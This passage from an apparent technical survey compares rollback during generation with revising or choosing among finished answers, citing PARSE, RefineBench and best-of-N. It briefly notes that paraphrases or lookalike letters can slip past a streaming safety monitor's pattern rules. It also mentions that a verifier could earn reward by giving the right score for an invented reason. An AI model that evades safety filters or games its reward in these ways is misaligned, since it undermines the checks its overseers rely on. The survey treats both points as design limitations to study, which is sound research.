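For guards that check every token, Kavumba and colleagues compute ρ, the ratio of the guard's time per decision to the generator's time per token. If ρ is below 1, the guard keeps up with the generator and adds no delay. If ρ is above 1, the guard delays each token by roughly ρ − 1 times the generator's time per token. Their two test generators took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token, so a guard that needed 20 milliseconds per decision would add about 10 milliseconds per token to the faster generator and nothing to the slower one.

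Yu and colleagues' timing test contained no alarms. When an alarm occurs, the system must discard what the generator wrote during the check. In the ten-block example, suppose a check takes a quarter as long as writing a block. The full answer would take 15.1 block times if writing and checking took turns, and 12.8 if they overlapped. Overlapping would also add about half a block of discarded text.

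Stopping at an alarm without regenerating saves compute. Across five datasets, Yu and colleagues' guard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer. A system that writes a replacement loses some or all of that saving.

A system can also save time by rewriting less. In the published version of Ko and colleagues' paper, correcting a wrong answer took 3.07 seconds when the rewriter replaced only the rejected sentences and 5.98 seconds when it replaced everything. The rewriter in this test was Llama 3.1 8B, so these times don't apply to the more accurate configuration with GPT-4o.

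### Rollback as a way to save time

In most of these systems, rollback improves answers but slows generation. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rollback to make a large model faster. Its system, PARSE, builds on speculative decoding, a common method for speeding up generation.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large target model reads them all in one pass. Reading several tokens takes little longer than writing one, because a large model spends much of its time loading its weights from memory. If the target gives a token probability p and the draft model gave it probability q, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards that token and the rest of the draft, then draws a replacement from the target's probabilities, adjusted for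 the chance that each token would already have been accepted from the draft. The final text has exactly the same distribution as if the target had written it alone.

Speculative decoding is a form of rollback with very short blocks, but its check measures agreement with the target model instead of correctness. The check passes a false statement if the target model would have written it too, and it can reject a correct sentence that the target model would have worded differently. Because of these differences in wording, the system usually accepts only a few tokens at a time.

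PARSE asks the target whether the draft is correct, which lets it accept much longer passages:

1. The draft model writes a complete answer.
2. The target reads the answer and judges whether it is correct. The system doesn't simply take the more probable verdict. It computes Pr(Correct) / (Pr(Correct) + Pr(Incorrect)) and returns the draft if the result is at least 0.998.
3. Otherwise, the target judges the prefixes that end after every 40 tokens, all in one pass.
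4. The target continues from the last approved prefix before the first rejection. If there is none, it writes the answer from scratch.

Some looser rules also let short or borderline drafts through.

The third step makes the method fast. A 400-token draft has ten such prefixes, and checking them separately would mean reading 40 + 80 + … + 400 = 2,200 draft tokens. PARSE reads the 400 tokens once and appends ten copies of a short marker that prompts a verdict. Each copy can attend to the question and its own prefix, but not to later draft text or the other copies, so the text after a prefix doesn't affect its verdict.

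The threshold is high because the target model tends to approve wrong drafts. Taking the more probable verdict caught only 60% to 70% of them, while a threshold of 0.997 caught nearly all. The higher threshold must also have raised the number of false alarms by about half, because the number of correct alarms grew by about half and the share of alarms that were correct stayed about the same. Yao and colleagues instead take that stable share to mean that the higher threshold hardly affects correct drafts.

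PARSE's draft model writes about four times as fast as the target model. If PARSE keeps a fraction *a* of the draft, the time it takes relative to using the target alone is roughly 1/4 + (1 − *a*), plus the time spent on checks. It therefore has to keep more than a quarter of the draft to save any time. Keeping 60% would make it about 1.5 times as fast as the target alone, before counting the checks.

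The main test used Qwen3-8B as the draft model and Qwen3-235B as the target. EAGLE-3, the comparison method, is a form of speculative decoding. Accuracy is in percent except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

| Benchmark | Draft alone | Target alone | PARSE | Speed-up, PARSE | Speed-up, EAGLE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.6 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 1.46× | 1.62× |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.8 | 66.8 | 63.6 | 1.62× | 1.48× |
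| GPQA | 36.4 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 1.25× | 1.36× |
| MATH | 76.4 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 2.24× | 1.71× |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 4.29× | 1.87× |
| MT-Bench | 7.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 1.75× | 1.61× |
| MBPP+ | 66.9 | 79.9 | 74.6 | 1.70× | 1.76× |
| HumanEval+ | 70.7 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 1.62× | 1.80× |

On MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MBPP+, PARSE was 3 to 5 points less accurate than the target model and closed only about 60% of the gap between the draft model and the target. Yao and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which understates it. The largest speed-ups came on GSM8K and MATH, where the draft model alone was about as good as the target or better. EAGLE-3, which uses speculative decoding and so doesn't require any loss of accuracy, was faster than PARSE on four of the eight benchmarks.

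The strongest argument for PARSE is that it works well with EAGLE-3. PARSE reduces how much text the target model has to generate, and EAGLE-3 speeds up the generation. The combination was 1.6 to 4.5 times as fast as the target model alone, and faster than either method by itself on every benchmark.

Without prefix reuse, the target had to start from scratch after every rejected draft, and the system was slower than the target alone on most benchmarks. Checking the prefixes in one pass also saved time. SpecReason, an earlier method that checks one passage at a time, reached similar accuracy but generated text more slowly.

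With models from different families, GLM-4.7 as the target and Qwen3.5-9B as the draft model, speed ranged from 2.53 times that of the target alone on GSM8K to 0.95 times on GPQA. The researchers had to choose new thresholds for this pair. The judge's instructions also differ by type of task. For code, the target is told to approve any answer that contains code for the right problem, so the programming results provide little evidence that it can find bugs.

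All these figures measure tokens per second and leave out the wait for the first word, which PARSE can lengthen. The target model alone writes about 95 tokens per second and can show its first word almost immediately. The draft model takes about a second to write 400 tokens, and a service that shows only checked text can't show anything until the target has checked the complete draft.

### What rollback cannot undo

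Rollback can't retract text that has already left the buffer, so a guard has to flag a forbidden phrase before the system releases the last piece of it.

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, proves an exact guarantee for a narrow version of this problem, in which a monitor blocks an answer once both text patterns in a pair have appeared. The monitor checks each new piece of text before releasing it and withholds the piece that completes a pair.

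In one example, the monitor forbids the pair "color" and "shape". The first piece of text is "color", which the monitor counts as a match for now. The next piece begins with "s", turning the word into "colors", so the monitor cancels the match. Later "color" appears followed by a space, which makes the match final. When "shape" arrives, the monitor withholds it and ends the answer.

Frost proves that the monitor always makes the same decision as a slower program that rescans the whole text before every release, however the text is divided into pieces. The two agreed in all of about 200,000 test cases. For a text of 16,384 characters released 64 at a time, the monitor took 30.2 milliseconds, compared with 96.6 for rescanning. With pieces of 512 characters, rescanning was faster, taking 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4 for the monitor.

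The guarantee covers only the declared text rules. It doesn't ensure that those rules describe harmful text well, and a paraphrase or a lookalike letter from another alphabet can get past them. Frost is the chief technology officer of the company whose product uses the monitor, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the tests. The user still sees everything before the withheld piece, including the word "color". If a system regenerated the ending instead of stopping, it would have to avoid "shape" for the rest of the answer, because it could no longer remove "color", the other half of the pair.

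Actions are harder to undo than text. Some language models can send emails, change files or make payments by writing a command that other software carries out. Once an email has been sent, deleting the command from the prefix doesn't recall it, and the generator may send it again because it no longer has a record of the first one.

A system can reduce this risk by running commands only after the evaluator has approved them, and by keeping a record of completed actions in the prefix when it rolls back. It can also try the commands on a copy of the files first. These measures don't protect against mistakes the evaluator misses. At the error rates in the ten-block example, 2.4% of approved blocks are wrong. If each block were an irreversible action, the chance of at least one mistake among the ten would be 22%.

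### Reported costs

Reports on these systems use different units for compute and waiting time, and most can't be converted into one another, so the rows below are not a ranking. For example, token counts usually leave out the evaluator, and the number of passes through a model doesn't determine the wait in seconds.

| System | Unit | Reported cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botta and colleagues, code task | Tokens generated per run | 39,443 | 38,231 without a verifier |
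| VGB, bracket task | Steps per answer | 393 | 17 for one-way generation |
| Hu and colleagues, self-criticism | Wait tokens | 57.1 | 40 for an answer with no rollback |
| Oh and colleagues | Passes through the model | 1.9 to 3.5 times as many | Greedy generation |
| Pu and colleagues, ten drafts | Seconds per mathematics problem | 7.2 | 29.8 with 100 drafts |
| Ko and colleagues | Seconds to correct a wrong answer | 3.07 | 5.98 for rewriting all of it |
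| Reset training, harmful requests | Seconds until the first token that stays | About 1 more | Same model without resets |
| Yu and colleagues | Milliseconds added per answer | 36 | 576 if writing pauses for each check |
| Frost | Milliseconds of matching per 16,384 characters | 30.2 | 96.6 for rescanning |
| *PGuard* | Tokens per second | Up to 2.9% fewer | Generator without a guard |
| Yao and colleagues | Tokens per second | 0.95 to 4.29 times as many | Target model alone |

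## Repairing or choosing among finished answers instead

Rollback can catch an error early, but the evaluator has to judge unfinished text. A system can avoid this by letting the generator finish and then revising the answer, replacing it, or choosing among several. Choosing among finished answers often works at least as well as guiding the generator as it writes. Revising an answer works well mainly when the evaluator supplies information the generator lacks.

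### What the evaluator gains by waiting

A complete answer is easier to judge than a partial one. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured how well a widely used evaluator's scores predicted whether a solution would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Tools also work better on complete text. Wu and colleagues had to patch unfinished programs before running them, but a finished program can be tested directly. Checking a finished answer also takes only one evaluator run, whereas checking a 50-block answer block by block takes at least 50.

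Finally, the evaluator can run outside the generator's serving system. Rollback requires control over how the generator continues its text, and efficient rollback requires access to the key-value cache. Someone who can only send questions to a commercial model and read its answers can still pass those answers to a separate evaluator.

### What each method sends back to the generator

Suppose the generator answers the earlier pen problem with "Four packs cost £6, so the change is £4."

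In critique and revise, the evaluator writes a criticism, such as "A pack costs £2, so four packs cost £8." The system sends the question, the answer and the criticism to the generator, which writes a new version. The evaluator can check that version too.

To rewrite from scratch, the system discards the rejected answer and sends the original question again. In best-of-N, it sends the question N times without waiting for any answer to be checked.

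| Method | What the generator receives | What the evaluator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revise | Question, earlier answer and criticism | A description of the fault |
| Rewriting from scratch | Question | Accept or reject |
| Best-of-N | Question, N times | A score for each answer |

An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, and the last two methods don't pass even that to the generator. Retrying without feedback therefore seldom produces an obscure fact, whereas a criticism that quotes the fact from a search result can fix the answer in one attempt. But with criticism, the generator's input also includes its earlier answer, which may lead it to repeat the mistake.

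### Critique and revise with tools

*CRITIC*, by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), is an early and influential version of critique and revise. For factual questions, it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, writing out its reasoning.
2. It writes search queries, reads short extracts from the results, and criticises its answer in light of them.
3. If the criticism finds no fault, the system returns the answer.
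4. Otherwise, the model receives the question, its answer and the criticism, including the search results, and writes a new answer.
5. The cycle repeats for up to three corrections.

With ChatGPT in early 2023, this raised the average word overlap with the correct answers by 7.7 points across three sets of questions. The gain was 2.3 points when the model had to supply the evidence from its own memory. An older OpenAI model gained nothing without the search engine.

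The tool mattered less in mathematics, where the model wrote a short program and an interpreter ran it. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it.

Gou and colleagues also ran a version that used the known answers to identify which factual answers were wrong, and revised only those. The gain rose from 7.7 to 12.4 points, so the ordinary version lost almost five points by making good answers worse.

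### Whether models can correct themselves without help

The first studies of self-correction, in 2023, suggested that models could improve their own answers without help. But Huang and colleagues soon reported that on reasoning problems, revision without good outside feedback often brought no consistent improvement. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still held for 34 newer models, including reasoning models, which check and correct themselves at length before answering.

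Their benchmark, *RefineBench*, has 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1, acting as judge, answers yes to all of them. The models had up to four chances to revise. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model at the start, separate finding a fault from fixing it:

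| What the model received | First answer | After revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| The items it had failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

Other models showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8% without feedback and to 98.4% with it. When the researchers disclosed only half of the checklist, models fixed those items and mostly left the others unfixed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a fault but fail to notice it. However, they wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution as well as the fault.

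Reasoning training helped a little. The reasoning version of one Qwen3 model gained 1.4 points from unaided revision, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. The gain may be small partly because reasoning models do most of their checking before they answer. After its first answer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% fewer reasoning tokens and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

Newer models still depend on what the critic knows. *Seq@K* (2026) gave three models 30 tasks each and measured how many of the criteria that failed in the first attempt passed in the best attempt:

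| Feedback between attempts | Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, independent attempts | 37.2% | 39.1% | 30.8% |
| Pass or fail only | 36.9% | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| Critic without the grading criteria | 26.0% | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| Critic with the grading criteria | 77.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% |

The first row is a control in which the model simply tried again and the grader picked the best attempt. This eliminated about a third of the failures, so without the control, researchers could mistake gains from extra attempts for gains from feedback. Pass-or-fail verdicts added no measurable improvement. A critic who didn't know the grading criteria helped two models and seems to have hindered the strongest one, though 30 tasks per model is a small sample. Critics in real use seldom have the grading criteria, but a list of the customer's requirements could serve a similar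 purpose.

### Feedback from running the answer

Small models seem unable to use test results, a form of outside feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared retrying from scratch with showing the model its failed program first, using code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Seeing the failed program lowered the success rate of the two smaller models by 6 to 7 points, and real error messages were not detectably better than uninformative ones. For the largest model, the best form of repair raised the success rate by 0.8 points, which is within the noise, and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

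Larger models have done better with feedback. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model. A search that used the results of earlier attempts beat best-of-N with the same number of attempts from the second round onwards. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), three of four recent models found better patterns with feedback than with independent proposals that used about the same number of tokens. The tasks differ too much to prove that size is the reason, but a designer with a small generator should probably start with retries that don't use feedback.

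### Training a model to find its own faults

The biggest change since the early negative findings is that developers now train models to judge finished answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes this training for a model that writes mathematical proofs. Before the training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

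The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason, so they trained a second model to check whether the faults it reported were real. The generator then had to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Leaving aside formatting, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment

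A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if its assessment is accurate and 0 if the assessment gives it full marks.

As the researchers allowed more rounds of writing and revision, up to eight, their own verifier scored the proofs substantially higher. Human experts graded a larger search, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, that search began with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, making 4,096 assessments before the first revision. Checking only finished answers therefore doesn't always mean running few checks.

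*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) explains why many rounds can help even when each one is unreliable. If each round corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b, then in the long run

share of right answers = f / (f + b)

If each round of revision corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the share of right answers approaches two thirds, so a majority vote over many rounds would usually settle on the right answer. In DeepSeek-R1's second round of revision on *RefineBench*, about 14% of wrong responses became right and 43% of right ones became wrong. If those rates continued, only about a quarter of responses would eventually be right.

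### Comparisons at equal compute

Critique and revise is worth using only if it beats spending the same tokens on more answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared the two approaches at equal numbers of generated tokens, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method did significantly better than repeated sampling. Six did significantly worse, and all six asked the model to judge or rewrite its own output. Several of the comparisons used the same questions, so these results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

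A model may be better at choosing between its answers than at revising them. In *V1* (2026), a model compared its finished answers in pairs. On hard problems, this raised accuracy from 40.2% for a single answer to 63.9%.

Tests comparing guidance during writing with choosing among finished answers have had mixed results. Cinquin and colleagues found that choosing the best of eight finished answers (best-of-8) solved an average of 72.7% of problems across 23 sets of mathematics problems. Beam search, which guides the writing, solved 71.9% but generated 2.6 times as many tokens. Picking the best of six versions of each step solved 71.6% with about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8.

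Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had better results with guidance in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained an evaluator on unfinished reasoning and used it to choose among continuations of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 256 answers per problem, this method solved 45.7% of competition problems, compared with 43.2% when they used the same evaluator only to weight a vote among finished answers. The gap is about 1.5 times its standard error, and it shrank to 0.4 points with two evaluators from other research groups.

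Results also depend on how heavily the search relies on the scores. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a small model with a budget of 64 solved 53.0% of MATH-500 problems with beam search and 65.8% with best-of-N. Adding a penalty to correct for unreliable step scores raised the accuracy of a guided search to 70.2%.

These searches choose among several continuations instead of erasing text after an alarm, so they are only indirect evidence about rollback. DiVR, which does erase text, was slightly less accurate than best-of-4 but used less computation. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) found that a search that could step backwards beat one that could only restart, given the same number of model evaluations, but it tested them on generating images and robot plans instead of text.

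*Once-More* (2026), by Gao, Ng and Wang, compares rollback directly with revising finished answers. Its system calls a verifier only for the roughly one quarter of passages about which the generator is most uncertain. If the verifier rejects a passage, the generator writes it again with the verifier's comments in the prompt and a lower probability for the rejected tokens. If the verifier rejects the new version too, the system returns to an earlier checkpoint. The table shows the results with Qwen3-14B as both generator and verifier. Self-Refine is a version of critique-and-revise that uses no tools.

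| Method | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveBench (reasoning) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.7% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| Self-Refine | 28.8% | 46.5% | 49.2% |
| CRITIC | 28.8% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Once-More | 36.7% | 52.5% | 55.6% |

Once-More also generated 17% to 21% fewer tokens than Self-Refine on the mathematics problems. This is good evidence against unaided revision but only weak evidence about revision with good tools, because CRITIC had no outside evidence in mathematics. Gao and colleagues didn't compare their system with best-of-N either.

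They did vary the length of the passages, which comes close to comparing early and late correction. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34% to 37% with passages of one to four sentences, but fell to 26.7% with passages of 128 sentences, the same as with no correction. This may be because late correction is less effective, or because the verifier ran less often. The system averages uncertainty over the whole passage, so a few doubtful tokens in a long one may not trigger a check.

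No one seems to have compared safety guards with a hidden buffer, such as CARE, to best-of-N at equal compute. There seems to be no such comparison for factual writing either, where Streaming-VR's experiment used answers that the generator had already finished.

### Writing more answers only when they are worth the wait

Best-of-N can waste time by generating 40 answers when one of the first few was excellent. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) split the work into two batches and make the second optional:

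1. The system requests a first batch of answers in parallel, scores them, and records how long this took.
2. It estimates u, the chance that a new answer would score lower than the best one so far.
3. For each possible size N of a second batch, it calculates the expected improvement in u.
4. It subtracts a charge for each answer and for each second of waiting. To predict the wait, it uses the time the first batch took, since a slow batch usually means a busy server.
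5. If any size is worth its cost, the system requests the best size. Otherwise, it returns the best answer it already has.

The expected improvement is

gain(u, N) = N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)

The first term is the average value of the best of N new answers on the same scale. The last term accounts for the system keeping the old answer if the new ones are worse.

Suppose u is 0.90, so ten more answers would gain 0.038 on average. If the system subtracts 0.001 for each answer and 0.004 for each second of waiting, a second batch of ten that takes five seconds has a penalty of 0.03 and is worthwhile. If a slower server takes ten seconds whatever the batch size, the penalty for ten answers rises to 0.05, and no batch size is worthwhile. If u is already 0.99, ten more answers would gain only 0.0005 on average, and the system should stop even on the faster server.

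Jacobson and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using answers that evaluators had already scored. They measured resource use by adding the number of answers to the waiting time, counting each second as a certain number of answers. The table shows how much the method reduced this total compared with best-of-40 at the same average quality.

| How waiting time depends on batch size | One second counts as 10 answers | One second counts as 100 answers |
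|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partly | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| In proportion | 14.0% | 28.2% |

In the best case, a version that ignored the measured delay saved only 9.9%. Some of the 28.2% saving must come from shorter waits. Best-of-40 took 2.5 seconds on average in that case, so its total cost was 40 for the answers plus 250 for the time, or 290. A 28.2% saving on that is about 82. Writing no answers at all would save only 40, so the average wait must have fallen by at least 0.4 seconds.

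However, the method saves almost nothing if the server can write 40 answers as quickly as one. The table also assumes that delays vary greatly and that the first batch's delay predicts the second's perfectly, which favours the method. The simulation measures quality by the evaluator's own score, so it doesn't show whether the answers were equally correct.

### Which approach suits which task

Rollback is most useful when a checker can recognise an error soon after it appears, as with an illegal move in a puzzle, a failed test or explicit instructions for causing harm. If an essay leaves out the main objection, or a proof never covers the last case, the checker can only detect the omission once the answer is finished.

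The choice also depends on whether the fault is local. Rollback keeps the good text before an error, which is especially valuable in long answers, but starting over is better when the plan itself is bad, as in the ten-block example.

A chat service that shows text immediately has to check it as it is being written, but a program that writes a report overnight can check the finished text.

The time and compute an evaluator needs limit how often it can run. A small classifier that reads hidden states can check every few tokens, while a web search, a slow test suite or a human reviewer is usually practical only for finished answers.

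The better method may also depend on how hard the question is. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, recommends guided search for harder questions when compute is limited, and best-of-N for easier ones. This makes sense because choosing among finished answers can't help if none of them is right.

### Checking during writing and again at the end

A system can use both approaches. Wang and colleagues' search ends with a weighted vote among the finished answers, which worked much better than returning the highest-scoring one.

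Adding a final check to the ten-block example, with the same error rates as before, would raise the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 94%. The system would write about 16 blocks per answer instead of 12, because it sometimes has to start over. This assumes that the final evaluator's errors are independent of errors in the earlier checks. If the same model runs both, it will probably miss the same faults, so the final check should use a different evaluator or a tool.

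*GPRM* (2026) gives the evaluator a complete text at every step. The generator writes eight full continuations from the current prefix, and the evaluator judges the next step of each one using the text that follows it. The system keeps a step that passes, discards the rest of the text and repeats. A ten-step answer requires writing 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440 steps, compared with 80 for best-of-8.
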